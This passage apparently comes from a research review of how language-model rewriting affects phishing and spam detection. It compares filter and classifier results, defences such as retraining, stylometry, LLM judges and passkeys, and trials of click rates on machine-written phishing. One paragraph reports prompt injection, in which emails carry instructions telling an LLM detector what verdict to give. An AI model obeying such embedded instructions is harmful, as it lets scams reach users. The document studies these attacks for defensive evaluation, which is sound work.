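Every filter did worse on rewritten mail. Gmail missed 11 of the 600 original Nazario messages and 117 of the most heavily guided rewrites, though it still caught four out of five messages that a model had reworded to evade it. The extra guidance made a large difference for the Nazario messages but very little for the Nigerian frauds, perhaps because a fraud that depends on promising a fortune is harder to make look ordinary.

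SpamAssassin missed 4% of the original Nazario messages and 1% of the Nigerian frauds, but in Josten and Weis's experiment it missed 38% of unaltered spam with headers and 91% without them. Together, the differences in collections and set-ups affected the filter's results more than any rewriting did in the tests by Afane and colleagues.

Gmail's errors on legitimate mail are another sign that the test's error rates are a poor guide to what reaches a real Gmail inbox. Gmail misfiled 27 of the 600 legitimate messages that went with the Nazario phishing, or 4.5%, about ninety times the 0.05% maximum Google has given for ordinary use. These messages were old newsletters and online discussion posts that the researchers sent to test accounts. Afane and colleagues describe the receiving accounts but not the sending ones, so the sender's reputation may have affected the error rates for both phishing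 and legitimate mail. The increase after rewriting is still informative because only the subject and body changed.

A small test the following year had very different results. Opara, Modesti and Golightly (2025), in *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, tested three email services with 63 phishing messages that GPT-4o had written from scratch. Gmail let 86% of them through and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. The published summary gives no rate for comparable messages written by people, so these figures cannot show how much machine writing helped the messages get through.

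Opara and colleagues also sent legitimate messages that a model had written. Yahoo flagged 58% to 66% of them as spam, and Outlook passed them all. Neither service separated the two kinds of mail well, which could happen if its filter responded mainly to something they shared, such as the sending account or the prose style. With 63 messages, the margin of error on Gmail's figure is about nine points either way, far too small to explain why Gmail passed 86% here and at most 20% in the tests by Afane and colleagues. Both teams used GPT-4o, so the gap more likely comes from the messages themselves and how the researchers sent them.

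### Trained classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can control more of the conditions when they test their own classifier instead of a live service, but they usually give it only text. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) cites an early experiment of this kind, in which accuracy fell from 96% on ordinary spam to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT.

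Liu and Stirewalt tested a later classifier in *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, a 2026 poster from Washington State University. They used about 82,000 labelled emails and trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell phishing from legitimate mail. Its detection rate fell from 99.7% to 88.0% after a language model rewrote the phishing emails. The older good-word attack, which adds harmless words, lowered it to 95.9% at worst. The poster does not give the number of rewritten messages or the false-positive rate.

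Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared ten detectors, five academic and five from industry, without retraining them. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both missed phishing and false positives and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is random guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on machine-written than on human-written mail. The best, SecureNet, dropped from 0.78 to 0.53. The tenth rose from 0.22 to 0.27, but both scores are poor. Chen and colleagues caution that some of the drop could be due to the human-written and machine-written messages coming from different datasets.

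Two of their comparisons avoid that problem. In the first, they tested the detectors on the same 1,600 phishing messages rewritten by three methods, and the results differed significantly between methods. In the second, they kept the requests the same and changed only the language model that wrote the phishing, which significantly changed every detector's catch rate. On one model's output, SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing and a detector published by Opara and colleagues caught 87.8%. Yet the two had almost the same overall score, about 0.20, which suggests that the second detector also flagged a great deal of legitimate mail. An evasion rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of detector, model and rewriting method, and it can look very different once false positives are counted.

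The main evidence against a general loss of accuracy comes from Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*. They used DataPhish 2025, a dataset of 3,075 emails, each in a human-written version and three language-model rewrites. They trained detectors on human-written mail, set each one to wrongly flag about 1% of legitimate messages, and tested them on phishing emails written by people and by language models. No test message was a version of one in the training data.

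| Detector | Human-written phishing caught | Model-rewritten phishing caught |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, phishing and legitimate mail | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Embeddings, phishing and legitimate mail | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Nearest examples, phishing and legitimate mail | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Embeddings, resemblance to known phishing only | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Word frequencies, resemblance to known phishing only | 44.0% | 27.2% |

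An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers even if they share few words. Rewriting defeated only the detector that looked for the wording of known phishing and had no training data from legitimate mail. The first detector in the table also counts words, but it was trained on both kinds of mail, and rewriting did not reduce its performance. In terms of the naive Bayes ratio, the rewrites no longer closely matched the old phishing, but they did not resemble this dataset's legitimate mail either.

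This is hard to reconcile with the results of Afane and colleagues, whose word-based classifiers missed 18 to 25 percentage points more of the Nazario phishing after the most heavily guided rewriting. The rewriting may explain the difference, because Afane and colleagues set out to evade filters and gave the model examples of how to do it. The legitimate mail in the training data also differed. The phishing emails are an unlikely explanation, since Hakim and colleagues found that about two-thirds of DataPhish's phishing test messages belonged to families that nearly duplicate a message in the Nazario collection. Testing both kinds of rewriting against the same classifiers would settle the question, but nobody has done so yet.

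Large language models used as detectors also differ in how well they classify rewritten emails. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, had a model produce 19,800 variants of 3,300 emails. Qwen-2.5-72B classified the variants less accurately than the originals, while the newer Gemini-3.1-Pro classified them as well as the originals or up to two points better.

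### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments rely on a few old public email collections. According to Toth and colleagues, the SpamAssassin collection dates from 2003 and the Nigerian fraud emails from 2007 or earlier. Some labels are also wrong. One message labeled as phishing in the Nazario collection was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

Commercial filters have had many years to learn these public messages. If Gmail recognised some of them as exact copies, any change of wording would have made it miss more, even if the new text was just as suspicious. Afane and colleagues had no control for this, such as the same messages paraphrased by people who were not trying to disguise them. The word substitutions in Josten and Weis's experiment serve as a rough control. They got almost nothing past SpamAssassin, so exact matching cannot explain the result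 of that experiment.

Old legitimate mail causes a different problem. Kulal and colleagues trained their classifiers on phishing from 2005 to 2014 and on legitimate messages that employees of the energy company Enron wrote between 1997 and 2001. A classifier can do well on such data partly by learning to recognise one company's mail or the vocabulary of a period. Hakim and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on older public mail and set them to misclassify 1% of it. The classifiers then misclassified 20% to 23% of the legitimate messages in DataPhish. The researchers attributed the errors to the change in legitimate mail, because rewritten phishing alone had no comparable effect. Toth and colleagues cite a test by Pajola and colleagues in which classifiers trained on old collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on newer, machine-written mail. The legitimate messages in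 that test were also written by models, so the loss can't be attributed to better scams alone.

Splitting a dataset at random can also inflate the baseline. In an earlier version of their work, Hakim and colleagues split DataPhish at random, and 96% of the test messages had another version of the same email in the training data. Their detector at the time caught 99.7% of the phishing among those messages, but only 82.1% among the rest. Liu and Stirewalt don't report checking for near-duplicates, so their baseline of 99.7% may be too high for the same reason.

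The classifiers in these tests had no sender reputation data, and usually no headers or link checks. A social media experiment suggests how much such signals can matter. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compares a text-based detector with one based on account behaviour. Altering the bots' posts to resemble human ones lowered the text detector's area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.842 to 0.785. The behaviour detector's score stayed at 0.981 because it never used the text. The experiment tested bots rather than emails, and its alterations were simpler than a language model's, but mail providers combine signals in a similar way.

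Testing a filter on text alone is more realistic for business email compromise, where the filter may have little else to judge. But Hakim and colleagues exclude mail from hijacked accounts, and the collections used by Josten and Weis and by Afane and colleagues consist mostly of mass mailings. Researchers have therefore tested rewriting mainly on the scams for which a provider has the most evidence besides the text.

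The filters were also trained on little or none of the rewritten mail, so these evasion rates apply at best to the start of a campaign. Afane and colleagues found that their classifiers recovered much of their accuracy after training on rewritten phishing. A test with a single round of rewriting cannot show how quickly a provider could do the same when every copy is worded differently.

None of these experiments tested whether the rewritten scams would still work on people. Josten and Weis measured how close each new text was to the original in meaning and found an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. This shows that the topic survived, but the rewritten message could still have lost the pressure or the promise that made people respond. Dalvi and colleagues had included this possible loss in their model of spam twenty years earlier. If rewriting tripled the share of a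 campaign that reaches inboxes, from 5% to 15%, but halved the share of readers who respond, the sender would get only 50% more responses. Afane and colleagues argue that more professional wording also makes recipients less suspicious, in which case the gain would be larger, but they did not test this on readers.

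## Tests of defences against rewritten mail

Rewriting can weaken a defence only to the extent that the defence depends on wording. A filter trained on last year's phishing depends heavily on wording, but a login key that works on only one website is unaffected. Most tests concern defences that analyse the text, and several of these catch rewritten phishing well. Their main weakness is how much legitimate mail they also flag.

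### Retraining and text normalisation

Retraining on disguised mail helped both the Hotmail filters and the classifiers that Afane and colleagues tested. Kulal and colleagues cite a similar result from 2023, in which Mehdi Gholampour and Verma added altered messages to the training data of a classifier built on BERT, an early language model. Its F1 score, which combines catch rate and precision, rose from 86.2% to 91.7%.

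If most of the machine-written emails in its training data are phishing, a classifier can also learn to recognise machine writing instead of fraud, and it would then misclassify legitimate mail written with a model. The data in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) include 47,575 emails from language models, of which 41,333 are phishing and 6,242 are legitimate. A classifier that labelled all of these emails as phishing would be right 87% of the time.

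The same paper found that machine-written phishing was closer in meaning to legitimate mail than older phishing was. A classifier may still be able to separate the two kinds of mail when they are more alike on average, though the similarity should make this harder. In the DataPhish experiment, detectors trained on both kinds caught rewritten phishing as often as the originals.

Text normalisation tries to undo a disguise before the classifier sees the message. Kulal and colleagues added a spelling corrector and a program that splits run-together words to the usual cleaning steps. They then used software that misspelled words or inserted similar-looking characters until a classifier let the phishing through, cleaned the successful messages and classified them again. For one of the four attacks they tried, the classifiers caught these shares of the disguised phishing:

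| Classifier | Usual cleaning | With spelling correction and word splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15.8% | 94.2% |
| Neural network | 18.2% | 88.8% |
| Random forest | 15.5% | 87.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 16.9% | 46.7% |
| Support vector machine | 85.1% | 77.5% |

Most of the gains are large, but the attack software targeted only the classifier, not the cleaning that followed. A sender who tests messages against a complete filter would look for changes that survive the cleaning.

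Language models also rarely misspell words, so spelling correction changes little in the mail they write. Kulal and colleagues tested 15 combinations of classifier and word representation on 88 phishing emails from ChatGPT and Llama. The extra cleaning raised the catch rate for nine combinations and lowered it for six.

Normalisation also made filtering of ordinary mail less accurate. In Kulal and colleagues' tests on mail from later years, it lowered the best F1 score from 86.6% to 84.4%. The published rates imply that the best classifier's false positives rose from about 800 to about 1,240 of 22,458 legitimate messages, or from 3.6% to 5.5%. Normalisation is a good defence against deliberate misspelling, but these results give little reason to use it against fluent rewriting.

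### Detecting machine-written text

Some researchers look for signs that a machine wrote the message. Opara and colleagues at Teesside University used stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, to measure 60 features of each email, and their best classifier reached 96% accuracy. The most useful features included the number of imperative verbs, the density of clauses and the use of first-person pronouns. Phishing often tells people to click or confirm something, so imperatives may reflect an email's purpose as much as its authorship. Opara and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that all the machine-written phishing came from one model.

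Even a perfect detector of machine writing would become less useful as honest senders adopted the same tools. Suppose language models write half of all phishing and 5% of legitimate mail. Machine authorship is then ten times as common in phishing and adds 2.3 to a message's naive Bayes score. If models come to write 40% of legitimate mail, the ratio falls to 1.25 and machine authorship adds only 0.2.

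Honest senders have good reasons to use these tools. *The email Turing Test* (2024), from the email security company Barracuda, mentions people writing in a second language and recent graduates who don't know business etiquette. A filter that penalises machine writing would harm these people most. Yahoo's filter may do so, since it flagged more than half of the legitimate machine-written messages in Opara's test.

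Many messages also have no single author. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, includes human text polished by a model, on the grounds that people plausibly write this way. It also reviews several systems that rewrite text to defeat detectors, including one that evaded commercial products.

Ordinary paraphrasing weakens detectors less. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), a new detector lost less than one percentage point when a program paraphrased the text, and two older detectors lost between 0.7 and 5.2 points. But the program wasn't designed to evade detection, and none of the texts were emails. Detectors may easily identify machine-written mail from a bulk sender who doesn't try to disguise it, but they can't distinguish that sender from an honest one who uses the same tool.

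### Language models as judges of intent

A provider can instead use a language model to identify what the sender is asking the reader to do and judge whether the request is suspicious. A scammer can reword every sentence but still has to make the request, so this approach should withstand rewriting better than word counts do.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, tested language models as phishing detectors on 381 emails. The models received the sender's address, the subject and the body, and gave each email a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a score above 50 as a detection.

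| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written spear phishing sent to study participants | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written spear phishing for invented targets | 250 | 100% | 2% to 50%, depending on the model that wrote it |
| Spear phishing by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Everyday phishing from online databases | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

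Claude caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails, or 97.25%, and had no false positives. All ten misses were everyday phishing, which Heiding and colleagues had expected to be easy. Their own tool wrote 301 of the phishing emails from similar instructions, so the test was much less varied than its size suggests. Claude's explanations also often mentioned the sender's address, so the result doesn't show how well it would have done on the text alone.

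The sample of 18 legitimate messages was far too small to establish a low false-positive rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them. Heiding and colleagues say the imbalance limits what they can claim about general email filtering.

GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the phishing emails. On average, it gave Claude's phishing emails a suspicion score of 24 and legitimate emails a score of 22, so a different threshold would hardly have helped. Both models date from 2024, and the difference between them shows that one model's result is a poor predictor of another's.

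In a preliminary test of 20 emails, models detected more phishing when the researchers asked directly how suspicious an email was than when they asked about its purpose. But the direct question led one of the five models, Mistral Large, to flag many legitimate emails.

### Weaknesses across languages and attacks

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 on text alone. The models correctly classified 95%, 94% and 88%, respectively, of a set of 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. The researchers then had GPT-4o reword phishing emails that the models had caught, which left 189 usable messages. GPT-4o missed 8 of the reworded messages, Claude 24 and Grok none. Grok's perfect result is less impressive because it flagged 24% of legitimate English emails in another part of the study.

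Unlike older filters, language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an email contains instructions to the model about what verdict to give. Hasan and colleagues tried six versions of this attack on the reworded phishing emails, and between 1.1% and 2.9% of the messages got through, depending on the model. In a separate test of one version on 1,000 original phishing emails, 12.3% got past Grok, 4.2% past GPT-4o and 1.3% past Claude. These figures may overstate the effect of the attack, because the researchers didn't first remove the emails that the models would have missed anyway.

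Translation caused far more errors. For each language, the test contained 170 legitimate and 9 phishing emails, translated from English by machine. The models caught at least eight of the nine phishing emails in every language, but their false-positive rates rose:

| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
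| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% |

Awkward translation may have made honest messages look suspicious, so honest mail originally written in these languages might be flagged less often. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a low error rate in English applies to other languages.

An accurate detector can also change its verdict when an email is reworded. Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, reworded emails and counted how often detectors kept their original verdicts. GPT-4 kept its verdict on 84% of heavily reworded messages, Llama 3 on 79% and DeBERTa, a smaller model trained for the task, on 75%. Their F1 scores had been much closer, between 93% and 96%. However, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 7% of messages even at the highest level of similarity to the original, so rewording accounts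 for about nine of the 16 percentage points of disagreement on heavily reworded messages.

Newer models appear to be less sensitive to wording, as Gemini-3.1-Pro was in tests by Toth and colleagues. Across all 23,100 emails, Gemini passed only 33 phishing messages as valid but flagged 398 valid messages as phishing. Qwen-2.5-72B passed 1,190 phishing messages but flagged only 29 valid ones. Neither was good at recognising ordinary spam, and Gemini classified 4,930 spam emails as valid. A model can't tell from the advertiser's intent whether an honest advertisement is unwanted, because that depends on the recipient.

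Gemini's results suggest that rewording alone no longer defeats the best language-model detectors. False positives are a greater concern, since Gemini flagged about 5% of valid messages as phishing, assuming such messages made up about a third of the collection.

### What a small error rate means for a large provider

Phishing is rare compared with legitimate mail, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than detections. The share of flagged messages that really are phishing is:

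precision = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all mail that is phishing, c is the share of phishing that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate.

Take a provider that screens 5 billion messages a day, the volume Microsoft reports. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is phishing and the rest are legitimate, and that a detector catches 97.25% of the phishing. It finds about 4.9 million phishing messages a day. The number of false alarms depends on f:

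| False-positive rate | Legitimate messages flagged per day | Flagged messages that are phishing |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 749 million | 0.6% |
| 2.4% | 120 million | 4% |
| 1% | 50 million | 9% |
| 0.05% | 2.5 million | 66% |
| 0.01% | 500,000 | 91% |

The top row uses an error rate that Heiding's test, with only 18 legitimate emails, was too small to rule out. The second row uses Claude Sonnet 4's rate in English. At either rate, a provider that blocked every flagged message would make email unusable. Even at 0.05%, the highest misfiling rate Google has given for Gmail, a third of the flagged messages would be legitimate. To show that a detector's rate is below 0.05%, researchers would need to test it on about 6,000 legitimate messages without an error, far more than either study used.

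A detector with a higher error rate can still be useful as a second check. Suppose that sender and link checks first pick out a group of doubtful messages, one in ten of which is phishing. With the same catch rate and a 1% false-positive rate, 92% of the messages the detector flags there would be phishing, compared with 9% when it screens all mail. In practice, the false-positive rate would probably be higher in this group, because legitimate messages flagged by one check are likely to be flagged by another.

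### Defences that do not read the text

Rewording an email does not change its sender or links, and the language models that Toth and colleagues tested classified messages better when given this information. With the sender, links and attachment names, Gemini passed 13 phishing messages as valid instead of 33, and flagged 215 valid messages as phishing instead of 398.

The benefit may be smaller on real mail. A language model had filled in many of the missing links and attachment names, and the researchers' rules limited the phishing variants to invented or lookalike domains. Real scammers also send from hijacked accounts and link to trusted services.

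The security company Proofpoint argues that AI is also weakening checks on behaviour, such as whether a sender's timing or request is unusual. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes its main example, an attacker who contacted more than 30 estate agents at the same company, each from a different account and about a different property, and then asked each of them to join a video meeting. The sending mailboxes were real but had no history with the agents, and no two messages were the same. The meeting link went through a genuine Google address that forwarded to an unrelated site.

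Proofpoint proposes judging a message by what it tries to make the recipient do, which is also what its own product offers. The case supports part of the argument, because varied text defeats filters that look for repeated messages, and a business that depends on enquiries from strangers can't treat a first contact as suspicious. But the messages passed the reputation checks because they used real mailboxes and a Google link, neither of which depended on better writing. The account also offers no direct evidence that a language model wrote the enquiries, and a person could have written 30 of them. Some familiar warning signs also remained, such as an enquiry that arrived at 2:58 a.m. and an urgent meeting invitation that followed 13 minutes later.

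Phishing-resistant login can protect an account even after its owner has fallen for a phishing email. When someone registers a passkey or a hardware security key with a website, the device creates a pair of cryptographic keys, gives the public key to the site and keeps the private one. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the private key for that site. The browser gives the device the domain it is connected to, so a lookalike site cannot obtain a signature that the real site would accept. The user also has no password to type into the fake page. One-time codes are weaker because a fake site can collect the code and immediately pass it to the real one.

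This makes the wording of a credential-phishing email almost irrelevant, as long as the real site doesn't also accept a password. It does nothing against scams that don't need a login, so an employee with a passkey can still pay a false invoice, install malware or trust a request from a colleague's hijacked account. An organisation can require staff to confirm payments by calling a number they already have. The language models in Heiding's test generated similar advice, which was to verify suspicious requests through another channel.

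### Awareness training

Many organisations also train staff to recognise phishing. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of such training, run at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. The researchers randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. Whenever employees clicked a phishing link, those in the training groups saw a lesson and the control group saw an error page.

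On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for the choice of email and other factors, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. They found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed a separate, mandatory annual security course and whether they clicked. The title of UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* overstates these results, since the lessons given after a click did prevent some later clicks.

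The lessons may have had little effect because few people read them. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The lessons also reached only employees who clicked, a median of 10% of recipients in each simulation. Over the eight-month trial, though, more than half of all employees clicked at least once.

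Earlier evidence on training is mixed. Laboratory studies often found large benefits, but their participants had volunteered and spent much longer on the material. In a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees, which Ho and colleagues cite, Lain and colleagues found that trained staff clicked more often than untrained staff. A smaller follow-up found a modest benefit from training, but emails that warned people about the consequences of failing worked as well.

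The choice of phishing email affected click rates far more than training did. In the control group, fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a fake password reset, compared with 31% for a message about a change to the vacation policy. The emails used different stories as well as differing in how well they were written, so the trial can't show how many more clicks a language model would get by polishing the same story. But if rewriting raised the average click rate by even two percentage points, it would more than cancel the benefit of the training.

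## Experiments on people: does machine-written phishing persuade better?

A language model could raise a scam's click rate by writing more convincing prose than the scammer would, or by tailoring each message to facts about its recipient. Someone who only rewrites a template gets just the better prose. To measure that benefit alone, researchers would have to change who wrote the text while keeping the story, the apparent sender and the personal facts the same. The published trials usually change several of these at once, and some of their best-known results depend on a few clicks.

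### Two trials with volunteers

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, recruited 112 people at Harvard through flyers and mailing lists. They promised each participant a $5 gift card and said they would send targeted marketing emails, without mentioning phishing. Everyone then received an email about a Starbucks gift card, in one of four versions:

- an existing phishing email from an online collection
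- an email by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time
- an email that the researchers designed by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making phishing credible and relevant
- an email by GPT-4 that the researchers refined using the same rules

| Email | Clicked, all participants | Clicked, active participants only |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
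| GPT-4 refined with the V-Triad | 43% | 81% |
| Designed by hand with the V-Triad | 69% | 79% |

The left-hand column is the better guide. Only 77 of the 112 participants answered the researchers' follow-up message, so Heiding and colleagues also calculated rates without the people who seemed not to be reading their email. But this drops only people who didn't click, which raises every rate.

GPT-4's email did better than the existing phishing email and much worse than the one designed by hand. With about 28 people in each group, the 11-point lead over the existing email is roughly three clicks. The gap between GPT-4's email and the hand-designed one is larger, but the hand-designed email also had a logo and named the recipients' university, which GPT-4's version left out. The researchers had asked participants about their hobbies and shopping, but chose a single theme to make the groups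 easier to compare. The trial therefore tested four versions of a mass mailing, with little individual tailoring.

In 2024, Heiding and colleagues ran a second trial in which software tailored the emails, with 101 people recruited in much the same way. Participants gave their university affiliation and field of work when they signed up. For half of them, a program searched the web for more information and wrote a profile, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write an email. This half was split into two groups, and in one of them the researchers could correct the profile or the text before sending the email. The other participants received either an email written by human experts or a control email adapted from ordinary spam.

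| Email | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control, adapted from spam | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Automated, with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The counts here, calculated from the published percentages, show how small the groups were. The automated emails clearly beat the control, but the true ratio between them could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 14.

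The control email was also a weak baseline. It mentioned a seminar, which suited a university audience, but was otherwise unrelated to the recipient. It differed from the automated emails in story, wording and use of personal facts, so the increase from 12% to 54% is the combined effect of all three.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the automated emails did as well as those written by human experts. The two rates are almost identical, but with groups of this size the true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote a different kind of email, an invitation to join a research project broad enough to interest people in many fields, while the model wrote about each person's own work. Heiding and colleagues doubt that the experts' email would do as well with a larger and more varied audience.

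A formatting mistake also complicates the comparison. It changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of their recipients clicked, which must mean eight people. Of the other 13 recipients, five (38%) clicked. If the mistake made the link more tempting, the experts' rate without it would have been lower than 54%, and the model may have done better than the experts, but the groups are too small to tell.

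Human corrections made no visible difference. The researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails in the assisted group, mostly by replacing a word or two, and the two automated groups each produced 14 clicks.

The two trials are thin evidence for the rapid progress that Heiding and colleagues describe, from GPT-4's poor showing in 2023 to a tie with experts in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably a better writer than GPT-4, but the 2024 trial also used a different story, gave the model far more information about each person and compared its emails with a different human-written one. The researchers' own quality ratings are thin evidence too. They judged that 71% of the 2024 emails needed no changes, compared with 25% in 2023, but all the 2023 ratings are multiples of 25%, which suggests that they rated only about four emails that year.

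### Where the 54% figure comes from

The 54% click rate later appeared in the *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025*, an annual survey of security threats (Microsoft, 2025). The survey draws heavily on data from Microsoft's own products, but this figure comes from the 101-person trial. The reference list cites a November 2024 preprint of the trial and adds a note on its claim that automation can make phishing up to fifty times as profitable.

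The preprint, Microsoft's report and the journal article of February 2026 therefore all describe the same 14 clicks, made by volunteers at universities who had agreed to receive emails based on information they had supplied. The click rate is a reasonable summary of that experiment but a poor estimate of how often employees click on machine-written phishing at work. A much larger trial of personalised phishing among employees produced a rate about one-fifth as high.

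### Personalised phishing at a German university

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent simulated phishing to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig as part of the university's regular security training. The recipients included researchers, administrators, technicians and working students.

The researchers started with only email addresses. They searched the web for each one and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. For most of these people, language models running on the researchers' own hardware summarised the search results in a profile, picked a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and wrote an email. The models chose the topics, mostly conference invitations, requests to collaborate and other university business. The researchers read every email before it went out and removed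 only four.

They compared these emails with three alternatives. In the first, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote personal emails by hand to 100 randomly chosen people with public information, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The other two were generic emails, with the same text for every recipient. One was a password-reset message adapted from the university's earlier training exercises, and the other was a staff survey invitation that the researchers chose from three GPT-4o drafts.

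| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues give the second rate as 10.0%, because they divided those clicks by emails sent and the others by emails delivered. This changes the rate only slightly. They conclude that phishing emails personalised by a language model have almost three times the click rate of generic ones.

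The trial has several advantages over the two with volunteers. It was far larger, its participants were employees reading their ordinary work email, and both kinds of author wrote generic and personalised messages. But its conditions differed from a real attack in ways that could have raised or lowered the click rates.

A week before the first emails, all staff received a message telling them that a phishing exercise was coming, linking to training material and asking them to delete anything suspicious. The university's administration and staff council required this warning. It probably lowered the click rates, since an earlier field experiment by Baillon and colleagues found that people clicked more without a warning. It also may not have affected every group equally. A reminder about phishing might help people spot a familiar scam, such as a fake password reset, more than it helps them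 spot a fake invitation to a conference in their own field.

The university also put the sending server on its spam filter's whitelist, so the click rates only cover messages that reached the inbox. The university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them, which suggests that the whitelist may not have mattered much. But the links led to a harmless training page, so checks for malicious sites were unlikely to flag them, and the result may not hold for real phishing.

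As in both volunteer trials, the researchers recorded only clicks, so nobody knows how many of the 330 people would have gone on to type in a password.

### Comparing people with similar online profiles

The largest problem with the near-tripling is that the groups contained different people. Only employees with public information about them could receive a personalised email. The 3,731 employees without any all received generic emails, and they made up 85% of the people to whom generic emails were delivered.

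People without public information seem to have used their university email less. Only 83% of the generic emails sent to them arrived, compared with 91% of those sent to people with public information, which suggests that more of their accounts were out of use. Some may also have rarely checked their working accounts. People without public information clicked on 3.6% of the generic emails that arrived, compared with 5.9% for people with it. Part of the apparent benefit of personalisation therefore comes from who received the emails.

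The design allows a fairer comparison. The researchers divided the people with public information into three groups by profile length and randomly assigned 200 people in each group to receive a generic email instead. The rates below come from the published counts of delivered emails.

| Public information | Personalised by model | Generic, written by model | Generic, written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
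| Little | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 7.6% (7 of 92) | 3.3% (3 of 91) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 7.2% (6 of 83) | 6.1% (6 of 98) |
| Much | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.6% (5 of 89) | 5.3% (5 of 94) |
| All three groups | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 4.9% (14 of 283) |
| None | not sent | 3.2% (47 of 1,471) | 4.0% (65 of 1,635) |

Among people with public information, the personalised emails got about 1.5 times as many clicks as the generic email written by a model, compared with 2.8 times in the full sample. Their advantage over the generic email written by hand was also smaller in this group, but by less: 2.1 times, compared with 2.5.

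The comparison with the hand-written email is statistically solid, but the one with the model-written email is borderline. It depends on just 18 clicks, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 1 (no advantage) to about 2.4. Dividing by emails sent instead of delivered makes the advantage slightly larger and just significant by the usual standard. Personalisation by a model probably helped at this university, but 1.5 to 2 times as many clicks is a better estimate than nearly three times as many.

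### What fluent wording adds

Most people who use a model to rewrite spam have no facts about the recipients, so the generic emails better test what rewriting alone can achieve. At TU Braunschweig, the model's generic email got 3.7% and the hand-written one 4.1%. Both went to a similar mix of people, so this comparison avoids the problem with the profiles. Given the group sizes, the model's email could really have been up to 0.9 percentage points better or 1.6 points worse.

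A gain of two points is therefore unlikely for this pair of emails. A gain of that size would be enough to cancel the benefit of training in the hospital trial by Ho and colleagues. However, the emails also differed in content, since one was a survey invitation and the other a password reset. Staff had seen similar password messages in earlier exercises, which should have given the model's email an advantage. Two such exercises at the university in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, so the story and audience alone can change the rate by more than the gap between the model's email and the human's.

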